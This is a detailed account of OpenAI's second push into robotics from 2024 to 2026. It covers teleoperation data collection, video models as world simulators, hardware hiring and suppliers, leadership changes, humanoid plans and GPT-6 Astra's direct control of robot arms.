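The training data came from about 500 hours of teleoperation. Figure labelled each clip by using another model to write the instruction that would have led to it, much as OpenAI's hindsight replay had relabelled failed attempts. Five hundred hours is about 6 percent of the time Zaremba's million recorded examples would have taken at 30 seconds each. The large network's training on internet data probably made up for much of the difference.

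Helix supports part of Adcock's case. Figure built the larger network from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so it evidently didn't need OpenAI for that part. Training the two networks together also requires access to the weights of both, so with OpenAI's model, either OpenAI would have had to share its weights or Figure would have had to hand over its robot data. It is much less clear whether a company must build both the model and the robot. Figure claimed that its robots had picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, but it gave no success rate and no comparison with its previous system. Physical Intelligence was working on the opposite assumption, that one model can serve many companies' robots. OpenAI had invested in both companies.

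Helix's successor, Helix 02, extended control to the whole body. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure attributes the robot's movement partly to a controller trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and partly to reinforcement learning in simulation, the approach OpenAI had used for its robotic hand.

Rivalry may also have played a part in the split, though Adcock gave technical reasons. A robot maker has good reason not to share its data and designs with a partner that is about to build robots. McKay mentions in *Figure AI Ends OpenAI Partnership to Focus on In-House Robot Intelligence* that OpenAI was exploring humanoid robots. OpenAI had publicly begun recruiting robot hardware engineers less than four weeks before Adcock's announcement.

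### A team for partners' robots

Forbes reported on May 30, 2024 that OpenAI was rebuilding its robotics team. Three sources told Forbes about the hiring, and one said the team was about two months old, which would mean it began around the time of the Figure 01 video. OpenAI confirmed after publication that it had started recruiting.

The team's job advertisement is the clearest evidence of its purpose. Oitzman (2024), in *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group*, quotes the main task as "training multimodal robotics models to unlock new capabilities for our partners' robots". The researcher would also collect robot data, run evaluations and work on improving OpenAI's "core models". Wodecki quotes another line, which describes the team as building "a suite of models" with partners across the robotics industry. Two of Forbes's sources likewise said that OpenAI wanted to coexist with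 robot makers, which would build its technology into their own systems. Forbes's sources did not know whether OpenAI would develop hardware.

Despite this coexistence, OpenAI had "gone head to head" with other companies for engineers, according to an account relayed in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI relaunches robotics unit four years after shutting it down* (2024). It also faced competition for customers, including from Covariant, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers. Covariant had recently introduced a model for robots called RFM-1. Before a robot moves a box, RFM-1 can generate a short video of how the movement might go, which the robot can use to find the most efficient way to move it. This was close to Zaremba's suggestion of returning to robotics through video models.

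In *OpenAI revives robotics team, aiming for collaboration in the robotics industry*, Chang and Chen list four members of the first team who had stayed at OpenAI in other jobs: Welinder, Zaremba, Bob McGrew and Lilian Weng, who led the safety systems team. McGrew announced his departure that September. It is not clear whether any of the four had a role in the new team. The advertisement promised applicants a place among its first members.

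### From "our partners' robots" to "our robots"

On November 4, 2024, the day Physical Intelligence confirmed its $400 million, Caitlin Kalinowski announced that she was joining OpenAI to lead robotics and consumer hardware, a job she held until she resigned in 2026. She had designed hardware for Apple's MacBooks, worked on Oculus virtual-reality headsets and led the development of Meta's augmented-reality glasses. *Former Meta AR glasses hardware lead joins OpenAI to lead robotics* (Mather, 2024) reports that she would focus first on OpenAI's robotics work and partnerships. OpenAI could have chosen someone with her background because it wanted to do more in robotics than supply models, but her responsibility for consumer devices could explain the choice equally well, and the word "partnerships" suggests that the plan from May was still in place.

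The first unambiguous sign that OpenAI planned to design its own robots came on January 10, 2025, when Kalinowski advertised its "FIRST Robotics hardware roles" in a post that ForkLog reproduces. An electrical engineer would help design "the sensor suite for our robots", and a manager would set up and run the laboratory. A mechanical engineer would work on "gears, actuators, motors and linkages", as Kowatek's *OpenAI has begun building out its robotics team* quotes it (actuators produce a robot's movement). OpenAI would have no reason to design gears if it only planned to fit its models to other companies' robots.

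Judging by the public documents, the change therefore came between May 2024 and January 2025, most likely after Kalinowski arrived. OpenAI may have made the decision earlier, since companies usually settle on a plan before advertising jobs for it. It may also have kept both aims for a time, since a company can build a few robots for research while selling models to other manufacturers.

OpenAI's reasons for changing course are less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* says that OpenAI seemed to have shifted its focus from pretraining to *test-time compute*, or letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. That could help a robot plan, but it does little to help it move its fingers, which need new commands many times a second. Kalinowski's background suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had decided it needed to control the hardware, much as Adcock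 argued for Figure a few weeks later. The advertisements don't confirm this.

### What the 2025 advertisements show

An undated version of OpenAI's job posting *Mechanical Architect, Robotics* lists experience with mechanical systems "intended for high volume (1M+)" among its preferred qualifications. This suggests that OpenAI wanted people who could design for mass production, but not that it planned to build a million robots. The qualification concerns applicants' past work, and many engineers who have worked on phones or laptops would meet it. Some reports inferred more from the new openings. McKay, in *OpenAI Posts New Hardware Robotics Jobs*, took them to mean that OpenAI's ultimate goal was full-scale production, perhaps of more than a million robots. That number probably comes from a line like this one in a job posting.

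McKay also saw a hint of humanoids in the advertisements' mention of limbs. The same undated version asks for experience in "limb design", along with actuators, motors and gearing. But a robot arm fixed to a table also counts as a limb, and OpenAI wrote that the team would explore "a broad range of robotic form factors".

The openings grew more ambitious over the year. In July 2025, under the same job title, OpenAI was looking for someone to define the "end-to-end mechanical architecture of our robotic systems", meaning the design of a whole machine. In August it advertised for an engineer to develop new touch and force sensors, at a salary of $380,000 to $460,000. OpenAI's *Mechanical Engineer (Sensing)* (2025) requires that the designs be manufacturable and lists the department as "New Product Explorations". This is the best hint from 2025 that OpenAI saw the robots as a possible product,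 though the department's name is weak evidence that the company had decided to sell them.

The new team's interest in touch is a change from the first team, which left the touch sensors on its robot hand unused because they were hard to simulate. That difficulty matters much less if a policy learns from recordings of real robots, since the recordings already contain whatever the sensors measured. The new team seems to have been moving toward this kind of training. In September 2025, Wired reported on job postings for work on training robots through teleoperation as well as simulation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*.

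Wired also found that OpenAI had been hiring people with experience of humanoids, including Chengshu Li, a Stanford researcher who had worked on standard tests for humanoid robots that do household tasks. The Decoder thought OpenAI's work would probably center on humanlike robots, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Li's background suggests that OpenAI was at least as interested in housework as in a particular body shape, and a robot that does housework was among the goals OpenAI listed in 2016.

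## The laboratory and the plan at the start of 2026

In 2021 Wojciech Zaremba thought OpenAI could return to robotics either by paying people to record a million examples of robots at work or by building much more powerful video models. By January 2026 the company was trying both. About 100 people in San Francisco were steering robot arms through household tasks, and OpenAI later said its researchers had expected progress to come from models such as Sora, its video generator.

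### Rubber ducks and toast

Business Insider revealed the laboratory in *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, which relied on unnamed insiders. The laboratory had opened in February 2025, the month Figure ended its agreement with OpenAI, and shared a building with the company's finance team. It had since more than quadrupled in size and employed around 100 data collectors, who were training a robot arm to do household tasks as part of a larger effort to build a humanoid. OpenAI declined to comment.

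If "size" means staff, the laboratory started with fewer than 25 people. *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, says the staff grew fourfold from 100, but 100 was the final number.

The equipment was cheap and fairly ordinary. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), which retells Business Insider's report in *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), the collectors steered Franka arms, a make that many research laboratories use, with a 3D-printed controller called GELLO. The controller is a small copy of the robot arm with the same arrangement of joints. When a person bends the copy's elbow, the real elbow bends too. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced GELLO in 2023, and it costs less than $300, according to 钛媒体.

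Early tasks included putting a rubber duck into a cup, and later ones included folding clothes and putting bread into a toaster. A machine resembling a humanoid stood in the laboratory, but most of the data came from the arms.

The local news site Grandview Independent reports that the laboratory ran three shifts around the clock. If 100 collectors were split evenly across the shifts, about 33 would be working at any time, so a few dozen arms would be enough.

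OpenAI's job advertisements read as if the company were running a factory. The *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* advertisement describes a "large managed workforce" supplied through a services partner, and the manager is expected to make big improvements in "throughput, reliability, and data quality". The *Field Engineer* advertisement mentions many robot workstations and "little tolerance for downtime". 钛媒体 found that the advertisements also list time per repetition and productivity per operator as measures. The advertisements show that OpenAI was trying to maximize the amount of usable data per working hour. They are undated, so they may describe a larger operation than the one Business Insider reported on.

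### From a recording to a policy

OpenAI has not published how it used these recordings. Imitation learning from teleoperation usually works like this:

1. The operator moves the controller. Software reads its joint angles many times a second and sends them to the robot arm.
2. A computer stores the camera images, the arm's actual joint angles, and the angles the operator commanded.
3. A person or another model labels the recording with an instruction, such as "put the bread in the toaster", and discards bad attempts.
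4. A program cuts the recording into short examples. The input is what the robot sensed at one moment, together with the instruction. The correct answer is what the operator did in the next fraction of a second.
5. The training algorithm compares the network's predicted movement with the operator's and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.
6. Researchers run the resulting policy on a real arm, look at where it fails, and ask the operators to record more of those situations.

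At ten examples a second, a 20-second recording of the toaster task provides 200 examples. If the operator moves the elbow from 40 to 42 degrees in one example and the network predicts 45, the error is 3 degrees and its square is 9. The simplest training rule penalizes the average squared error over all joints and examples.

A well-known flaw of this rule is that it averages different ways of doing the same task. Suppose a milk carton is in front of the toaster, and half of the operators reach around it on the left and half on the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error lies in the middle, so the arm hits the carton. Many newer policies avoid this by *denoising*. During training, the algorithm adds random errors to the recorded movements, and the network learns to remove them. To choose a movement, the policy starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps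 until they resemble a movement an operator would have made. The arm goes left or right depending on the starting numbers, but seldom through the middle.

Good operators also rarely make mistakes, so their recordings contain few recoveries, as OpenAI had found with its block-stacking robot in 2017. A small error by the policy takes the arm off every recorded path, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors build up. A laboratory with people at the controls can let the policy run, have an operator take over when something goes wrong, and record the recovery. OpenAI's *Robotics Software Engineer* refers to a "data collection and evaluation program", so OpenAI probably tested its policies as well as recording examples.

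How the recordings would help a humanoid is less obvious. A Franka arm and a humanoid's arm differ in length and joint arrangement, so the humanoid can't use the recorded joint angles directly. Developers can convert them into gripper positions in space, which carry over better. Recordings from a two-fingered gripper still contain no examples of how to use five fingers. Knowledge about the task itself, such as where to take hold of a shirt, should transfer most easily.

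### How many hours a year

Business Insider's figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a laboratory could record. The estimate assumes that the 100 collectors are the total for all three shifts, and that each works eight hours a day, five days a week and 48 weeks a year, always with a working arm to steer. Eight hours is realistic, since the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a robot operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Together the collectors would work 192,000 hours a year. How much of that becomes usable data depends on two shares that can only be guessed.

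| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per year | 192,000 | 192,000 | 192,000 |
| Share of that time spent recording | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of recordings worth keeping | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Usable hours per year | 24,000 | 77,000 | 121,000 |

The rest of the time goes to breaks, putting the bread back on the counter, and waiting for repairs. The laboratory probably recorded less than this in its first year, because it was still growing. If the staff rose steadily from 25 to 100, the middle estimate for that year falls to about 48,000 hours.

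Even the low estimate is large compared with published robot datasets. DROID, a public dataset from 2024, contains about 350 hours that 50 people at several institutions recorded over a year, also with Franka arms. The middle estimate is about 220 times the size of DROID. Figure had trained Helix on about 500 hours. The Chinese robot maker Unitree used roughly 2,500 hours of real-robot data for one of its models, according to 凤凰网. Zaremba's million examples, at 30 seconds each, would have taken this staff less than six weeks to record.

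It was not the largest collection in the industry, though. The startup Generalist claims more than half a million hours, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Its data came from people wearing pincers that recorded their movements as they worked by hand, rather than from teleoperation, so the company did not need a robot for each person.

Hours are also a poor measure of variety, which the first team had lacked. A thousand hours of pouring the same cup of coffee can make a policy reliable at that task but will do little to help it work in a different kitchen. DROID's contributors moved their robots around to record in 564 scenes. OpenAI's collectors worked in one building. They evidently changed the objects and tasks, but the laboratory had room for only a limited number of objects.

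### Sora as a source of physical knowledge

Internet video has the variety that a laboratory lacks. It shows millions of kitchens and nearly everything people do, but it does not include the motor commands a robot would need to do the same things.

OpenAI described its plan to use video models for robotics only after dropping it. In November 2026, the company told Fortune that at the start of the year its researchers had assumed the best way to make progress in robotics was to build on models such as Sora. Their reasoning, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, was that such a model needs some implicit understanding of how the physical world works to create realistic videos. The published statement does not explain how Sora was supposed to control a robot or whether the laboratory's recordings were part of the same plan. Because OpenAI was explaining a change of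 course, its statement may also make the earlier plan look simpler than it was.

OpenAI had already put forward this idea in February 2024, in its technical report on Sora. *Video generation models as world simulators* called larger video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". As evidence, OpenAI pointed to behavior that nobody had programmed into the model. In some videos, people and objects stayed the same after passing out of view, and in another a painter's brushstrokes remained on the canvas. OpenAI also admitted that Sora got some basic physics wrong, such as the way glass shatters.

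That was evidence about how videos look, and OpenAI reported no experiments with robots. Two weeks later, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024) suggested that the models OpenAI was to build for Figure would likely draw on Sora. This was the reporter's inference, and nothing in the later Figure 01 video confirmed it.

A video can also look right but be a bad guide for a robot. A viewer can't see how hard a hand is squeezing an egg, so they will accept a grip that would let the egg slip.

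### Getting movements out of a video model

A robot can use a video model in several ways, and OpenAI has not said which of them it intended.

In the most direct method, the model takes the current camera image and an instruction, and generates a short video of the robot's gripper picking up the bread and lowering it into the toaster. A second network, called an *inverse dynamics model*, then takes each pair of neighboring frames and predicts the movement that would turn the first into the second. If the gripper is two centimeters lower in the next frame, the network outputs the joint movements that lower it by two centimeters. The robot carries out the first part of the resulting sequence of movements, takes a new picture, and starts again.

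This method is attractive because it divides the labor. The video model can learn what making toast looks like from ordinary videos, which have no recorded motor commands. Only the second network needs robot data, and its job is much the same whether the robot is making toast or folding a shirt. But the robot will try to follow whatever the video shows. If the video shows bread passing through the side of the toaster, the second network will still produce a movement, and the real gripper will hit the metal. Generating video is also slow compared with how quickly an arm needs commands, a problem Zaremba foresaw in 2021.

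Developers can instead turn the video model into a policy by training it further on robot recordings, so that it outputs movements as well as pictures. Many video models, including Sora, work by denoising, which means they start with random noise and clean it up into a video. Many robot policies choose movements the same way, so one network can learn to do both. Developers hope that what the network has learned about how objects move will help it choose movements, so that it needs fewer demonstrations.

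NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, has a similar design. According to 凤凰网, the model takes in recent video, an instruction and the robot's state, and denoises the next stretch of video and movements together. The robot carries out the movements, and the cycle repeats. On 50 tasks that the model had not been trained to do on that robot, it succeeded 40 percent of the time on average. NVIDIA then trained it for about half an hour on a single graphics card with five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of robot data, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

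Those demonstrations total 250, or at most two and a half hours of recording, which is very little for a laboratory like OpenAI's. If a well-prepared model needs only minutes of data for each new task, it makes little sense to record thousands of hours of one task, such as making toast, and a large staff is better employed recording as many different tasks as possible. It is unclear from these figures how much of the success was due to predicting video, because they include no comparison with an otherwise identical model that predicts only movements. The figures appeared too late to have influenced OpenAI's plan, but they suggest it was reasonable.

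A video model can also serve as a simulator. Given a proposed movement, it predicts what the camera would see if the robot made it. A robot could compare several movements this way before choosing one. Researchers could test a policy in a thousand generated kitchens, or train it there by reinforcement learning, as the first team had done in MuJoCo. They would not have to build a simulated cube, bevel its edges and choose a range for its friction, which had been one of the first team's greatest burdens.

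The laboratory's recordings would matter here too. Internet videos show what happened but not which command caused it, so a model needs robot data to learn which command closes the gripper. A learned simulator also has its own reality gap. A policy trained in one for long enough may learn to exploit its errors, for example by lifting a cup in a way that works only because the simulator models friction poorly. Training would still require a way to judge success, though a model that understands images could perhaps do this from the generated video.

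All of these methods use ordinary video for variety and robot recordings to connect it to movement. OpenAI has not described its laboratory and its work on Sora as parts of one design, though they would have complemented each other well. The laboratory would have been just as useful for training a vision-language-action model without video generation.

### Gears, motors and magnets

OpenAI was also looking for suppliers. In an October 2025 letter responding to a request from the White House's science office, OpenAI (2025) promised partnerships and investments in American manufacturing to advance its work in "AI robotics and devices". On January 15, 2026, it published a call for manufacturers, *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026), which covers robotics, consumer electronics and data centers.

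For robots, OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026) lists actuators, precision bearings, gearboxes, motors, permanent magnets, power electronics and harmonic drives. A harmonic drive is a compact gear with a flexible toothed ring. It turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement with almost no play, so it suits robot joints well.

These are the parts of a robot that produce movement, so the document supports the conclusion, drawn from the 2025 job advertisements, that OpenAI meant to design its own robots. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI planned to mass-produce them. The list for consumer devices begins with final assembly and testing, but the list for robots contains only components. OpenAI may have wanted to assemble the robots itself, or may not yet have planned their assembly. One person familiar with its strategy told Business Insider that its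 hardware projects, including robotics, were in early development.

The schedule was also slow. Companies had until June 2026 to submit proposals, and OpenAI set deadlines of March 2027 for selecting suppliers and April 2027 for starting joint planning, though it expected some partnerships to begin sooner. It said it aimed to move much of its hardware manufacturing to the United States over ten years. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026) noted that the company did not say how much it intended to spend. A call for proposals commits a company to very little, so OpenAI could drop the robotics part and lose almost nothing.

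### A warehouse in Richmond

OpenAI told employees in December 2025 that it would open a second laboratory in Richmond, across the bay from San Francisco, according to Grandview Independent's summary of the Business Insider report. OpenAI's contracting agency was already advertising for a "robotics operator" there. On March 9, 2026, the county recorded an OpenAI lease on a 202,371-square-foot warehouse in Richmond's port. The warehouse is across the street from a former Ford assembly plant, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI’s Bay Area leasing streak nabs Richmond industrial deal* (2026).

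The lease does not state the building's purpose, and OpenAI made no announcement. The link to robots is an inference from the earlier report, but a good one, because the city matches and the lease came three months after employees heard of the plan. CoStar News' *OpenAI inks deal for potential robotics hub in California’s Bay Area* (2026) went further and raised the possibility that OpenAI would make robots there.

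The port director, Charles Gerard, told the local news site Richmondside that he understood OpenAI would use the building for "operational software and hardware development and testing" and not as a data center. Mayor Eduardo Martinez said he had been told that it would operate around the clock and bring 730 jobs, but he did not know how many of them would be new. Those hours are consistent with a laboratory with three shifts, but many factories also run at night.

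The warehouse has an electricity supply of more than 14,000 amperes, comparable to a small data center's, according to 钛媒体. This is probably because it was built for the previous tenant, Moxion Power, a maker of large portable batteries that went bankrupt in 2024. 钛媒体 suggested instead that OpenAI wanted to train models next to the robots, but Gerard's statement also counts against that theory.

The officials who spoke to Richmondside did not mention robots or data collection. If half of the 730 jobs went to data collectors as productive as those in the middle estimate above, they would record about 280,000 usable hours a year, more than half of what Generalist says it has collected in total.

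## From video generation to a public robotics team (March–September 2026)

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had been building up OpenAI's robotics organization since November 2024, resigned on March 7, 2026, two days before the county recorded the lease on the Richmond warehouse. Later that month OpenAI announced it was closing Sora, its video generator. By the end of May the company was publicly recruiting for a team called OpenAI Robotics, headed by the researcher who had led Sora's development.

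### A resignation over the Pentagon

Kalinowski resigned over OpenAI's agreement to let the US Department of Defense use its models on classified networks, not over the robotics team's work. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* that the department's talks with Anthropic, a rival AI company, had collapsed after Anthropic pushed for strict limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics, including some OpenAI employees, objected that OpenAI had stepped in after Anthropic refused the terms.

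In her posts on X and LinkedIn, Kalinowski accepted that AI matters for national security, but objected that spying on Americans without court supervision and weapons that kill without human approval were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits over Department of Defense deal* (2026), she also called the announcement rushed and said it lacked defined guardrails.

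OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both uses. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the company's red lines as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". This reply addressed the agreement's terms, but Kalinowski had complained mainly about how OpenAI reached it. Sam Altman had already partly agreed with critics on that point, admitting that the rollout looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*.

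Accounts of her job vary. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) calls her the head of robotics and consumer hardware, while Oreskovic says she led the hardware and robotics operations teams. Michigan Public describes her as a "member of technical staff", a title that AI companies give to people of very different rank, and says that she worked on expanding the robotics organization. She probably ran engineering and operations rather than research on robot models.

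OpenAI confirmed Kalinowski's resignation and told reporters it had no plans to replace her. The company kept advertising for hardware engineers, so it seems more likely that someone already there took over her work than that robot hardware had become less important to OpenAI. Kalinowski wrote that she was proud of what the team had built and would stay in "responsible physical AI". Her departure is therefore poor evidence of trouble inside the robotics program, though the program lost its most experienced hardware manager.

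### Sora closes and its researchers turn to robots

Several accounts connect Sora's closure with an instruction to drop "side quests", a video-game term for optional missions. They disagree about who gave it. In one undated passage, 宋 attributes an order to cut all side quests to Altman. In another, 宋 reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees in March 2026 to concentrate on the core business and not let side projects distract them. The Simo account is more reliable because it specifies an audience and a month, and the month fits the closure. Altman may well have said something similar, or the order may have been attributed to him because he runs the company.

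The instruction explains why OpenAI would close a video app. It doesn't explain what OpenAI did with the people who had worked on it. When OpenAI announced the closure, it said that the team would turn to advanced robots and AI models that can interact with the physical world, according to 秦 (2026), in *OpenAI官宣进军机器人赛道*, a report from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* adds that the team joined an existing research program on *world simulation*, which Aditya Ramesh led. (宋 has the Sora team merging into OpenAI's main line of work instead, which is hard to square with these more specific accounts.)

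The shift from the video app to robotics makes more sense if OpenAI considered the app a distraction but the research behind it part of its main work. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected video models to give robots their understanding of the physical world, and they could keep pursuing that without a public video app. Robotics would otherwise seem an odd choice for a company trying to get rid of a distraction, because a household robot was much further from earning money than a video app and needed motors, laboratories and staff to run them. Closing the app presumably also freed computing power, though not necessarily for robots.

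Altman was apparently still undecided about whether robotics belonged to the core business. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had considered running robotics and consumer hardware as independent businesses, which could have raised money from outside investors. The plan failed partly for accounting reasons, according to 凤凰网's summary of the report. A company that controls another generally has to include the other's assets and losses in its own accounts. If OpenAI had kept control of a robot company that lost $1 billion a year, the whole loss could still have appeared in OpenAI's results, even with outsiders paying for part of it.

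This mattered because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion according to 秦. The episode is also the clearest sign from before the summer that robotics was under financial pressure, since Altman had looked for a way to share its costs with someone else and had not found one.

### Altman presents OpenAI Robotics

On May 31, 2026, Altman announced on X that OpenAI Robotics was hiring. He wanted hardware, operations, systems and machine-learning engineers to help "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society", as quoted by traeai, an AI news site. The word "manufacture" goes further than the company's earlier statements. In 2024 it had advertised for people to train models for partners' robots, and its January 2026 call for suppliers covered only robot components.

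According to *OpenAI is hiring robotics engineers*, Altman wanted the team to work in the short term on robots "to support skilled workers to build our future infrastructure". In the long term, he imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need".

He also said that Ramesh's world-simulation research had developed quickly over the previous year and had become OpenAI Robotics. Ramesh had invented DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, before leading the work on Sora. OpenAI expected robots to learn physics from video, so a specialist in generating images and video was a natural choice to lead the team.

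Altman wrote that the program was based on having researchers in robot hardware and machine learning design their parts together. OpenAI's first robotics team, which bought its robot hand from another company, had to work around sensors it couldn't simulate and parts that kept breaking. A group that designs both the robot and the model can choose sensors whose readings the model can use, and joints that survive a long day of data collection. Brett Adcock had made much the same argument when Figure stopped using OpenAI's models.

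Altman did not say in the post what he meant by infrastructure. By September he was talking about robots to build and maintain data centers, and in October he returned to the idea on the podcast Cheeky Pint. In *Sam Altman: self-replicating data centres are ‘within grasp’*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI would apply its robotics program to data centers. "Self-replicating" presumably means that the AI running in one data center would direct robots that help build the next.

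Data centers have advantages over homes as a first market. OpenAI needs many of them, so it could be its own first customer, and they are far more regular inside than a kitchen, with the same racks and cables repeated thousands of times. But installing a server is quite unlike the work OpenAI's data collectors had been recording in San Francisco, where they folded clothes and made toast. Those recordings suited the personal robot that Altman put in the distant future better than the robots he said would come first. OpenAI may have intended the household tasks as general practice in handling objects, or its priorities may have changed after the laboratory opened.

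### A team 166 days old, or two years

When Fortune reported in November that the robotics team no longer existed as a separate unit, many readers read that it had lasted 166 days. That figure comes from 宋 and correctly counts the days from May 31 to November 13. However, Fortune and 凤凰网 both date the team's rebuilding to 2024.

Both can be true, because they start from different events. On May 31, Altman presented the team under the name OpenAI Robotics. He wrote that an existing research program had become OpenAI Robotics and that the team was hiring. Some outlets treated this as the team's founding. LatestLY's *OpenAI Robotics Hiring Engineers To Manufacture Robots* reported that OpenAI had "officially announced the formation" of a dedicated division. In September, *奥尔特曼：OpenAI肯定会研发人形机器人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, said that the company had founded its robotics unit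 that year.

There is plenty of evidence that the team started earlier. In May 2024, Forbes described a robotics team that was about two months old, and the data-collection laboratory opened in February 2025. Twelve weeks before the team's supposed start, Kalinowski wrote in her resignation post that she cared deeply about "the Robotics team". Even 宋, whose article opens with the 166 days, describes the hiring of 2024 and calls May 31 the team's first public appearance.

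The team most likely formed when two groups merged. One group, at least part of which Kalinowski ran, had been collecting robot data and designing hardware since 2024 or early 2025. The other was Ramesh's research program, which came from video generation. OpenAI has not said when they joined. Altman's "past year" suggests that Ramesh's group was moving toward robots by the middle of 2025. Kalinowski's departure without a successor would have made it easier to put everyone under Ramesh.

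The decision to dissolve the team in November seems less impulsive when the work before its public debut is counted. The team had been public for only 166 days, but OpenAI had spent about two and a half years on its second attempt at robotics.

### A humanoid, and a demonstration in 2027

Through 2025, the evidence that OpenAI wanted to build a humanoid came from job advertisements, new employees' backgrounds and unnamed insiders. Altman confirmed the plan in an interview for the podcast Sources. When the host asked whether OpenAI was working on humanoids or data-center robots, he answered "Both" and added, "We will definitely do a humanoid" (humanoid.guide, *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*).

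IT之家 dates the podcast to September 2, 2026. Mossalgue, in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*, gives the date as August 26 and calls it an interview for TIME, but names Alex Heath, host of Sources, as the interviewer. Both accounts probably describe the same conversation.

Altman favored a human shape because people have built the world around their own bodies, down to cars and computers, so a machine of the same shape should fit into it. OpenAI would also make robots in other shapes where a human form brought no advantage, including for data centers. He declined to describe the humanoid's design, which he considered "less important than really figuring out the brain that makes the robot work", according to bdnews24.com's *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026). He had given Bill Gates the same order of importance in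 early 2024, but OpenAI was now designing a body as well.

Altman gave the 2027 target in a separate interview, with Fortune. "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027," he said, but he did not expect robots to be walking the streets for several more years. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the remark on September 13 in *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее»* (2026). He probably made it in the interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that the magazine published two days later as *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

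In October the remark circulated again in a more definite form. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) presented a statement hedged with "I think" as an announcement, and combined the two interviews into a single appearance on a podcast that it attributed to Fortune. It also claims that the Dactyl project now drives the development of OpenAI's custom motors, which is unlikely because Dactyl was a project about training a policy and used a robot hand made by another company.

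Altman's promise was fairly modest, since a demonstration needs to work only once on camera. The Rubik's Cube hand had become famous despite failing most of its full scrambles. According to humanoid.guide, OpenAI had disclosed no prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner. It had also given itself until March 2027 to select suppliers of motors and gears, so a robot shown that year would most likely be a prototype rather than an early production unit.

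### The September openings

By September, though, OpenAI was recruiting as if it meant to build robots. Business Insider counted 27 open robotics positions, up from 11 in May, according to 凤凰网. 宋 says that OpenAI posted 19 positions with Altman's announcement on May 31. If both counts are right, Business Insider made its May count before the announcement, and much of the growth came with those 19 postings. The openings ranged from machine learning and robot control to electronics, actuators, firmware (the software built into a device's chips) and data collection. Some involved manufacturing hardware at scale.

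The highest base salary, $500,000, was for a machine-learning engineer who would build the distributed data systems for training robots (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K*). These systems store the recordings and deliver them to the computers that do the training. If the San Francisco laboratory produced 77,000 usable hours a year, the middle estimate given earlier, and each arm had three cameras, the systems would have to handle 231,000 hours of video a year from that laboratory alone.

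Cross concludes that OpenAI was paying the most to solve its shortage of data, not for humanoid hardware. That fits what the company had been doing since 2025, but salaries also reflect what other employers would pay, and in 2026 they were paying machine-learning engineers extremely well. The difference in pay was not large either. A year earlier, OpenAI had offered up to $460,000 for an engineer to develop touch sensors.

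The vacancies also show only which roles OpenAI wanted to fill, and the company has not said how many of the 27 positions it filled. In September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its managers were evidently still planning for a robotics program with its own data and machines.

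## GPT-6 Astra controls robots (September–November 2026)

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, as a general-purpose model for work on computers. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, concentrates on software, science, browsing and office tasks, but it also includes 3D models that Astra made, such as a car transmission. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that this spatial skill made people wonder whether Astra could control robots, and within days they had connected it to robot arms. By the end of October, it had outperformed policies trained specifically for robots in several simulated tests. But it was slow, expensive and bad at precise work, and its results on real robots ranged from excellent to very poor.

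### How direct control works

Roboticists had used language models before, mostly as planners. In Google's SayCan (2022), a language model broke the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, and other software carried out each step. OpenAI's model in the Figure 01 robot had a similar role. In *direct control*, the general-purpose model chooses the robot's movements itself, with no trained robot policy beneath it.

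Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, describe one such setup in detail, for a simulated robot with two arms.

1. A program sends the model the task, pictures from three cameras, the positions of the grippers and the joint angles.
2. The model reasons about the scene and writes down a target for one or both grippers: where to go, which way to point and how far to open.
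3. Conventional software works out which joint angles would put the gripper there, a calculation called *inverse kinematics*, and plans a path. If it can't, it returns an error and the model tries another target.
4. The arm follows the path, with 25 commands a second.
5. The program takes new pictures, measures how far the gripper ended up from its target, and sends both to the model. The loop repeats until the task is done, the model gives up, or it has used its 100 turns.

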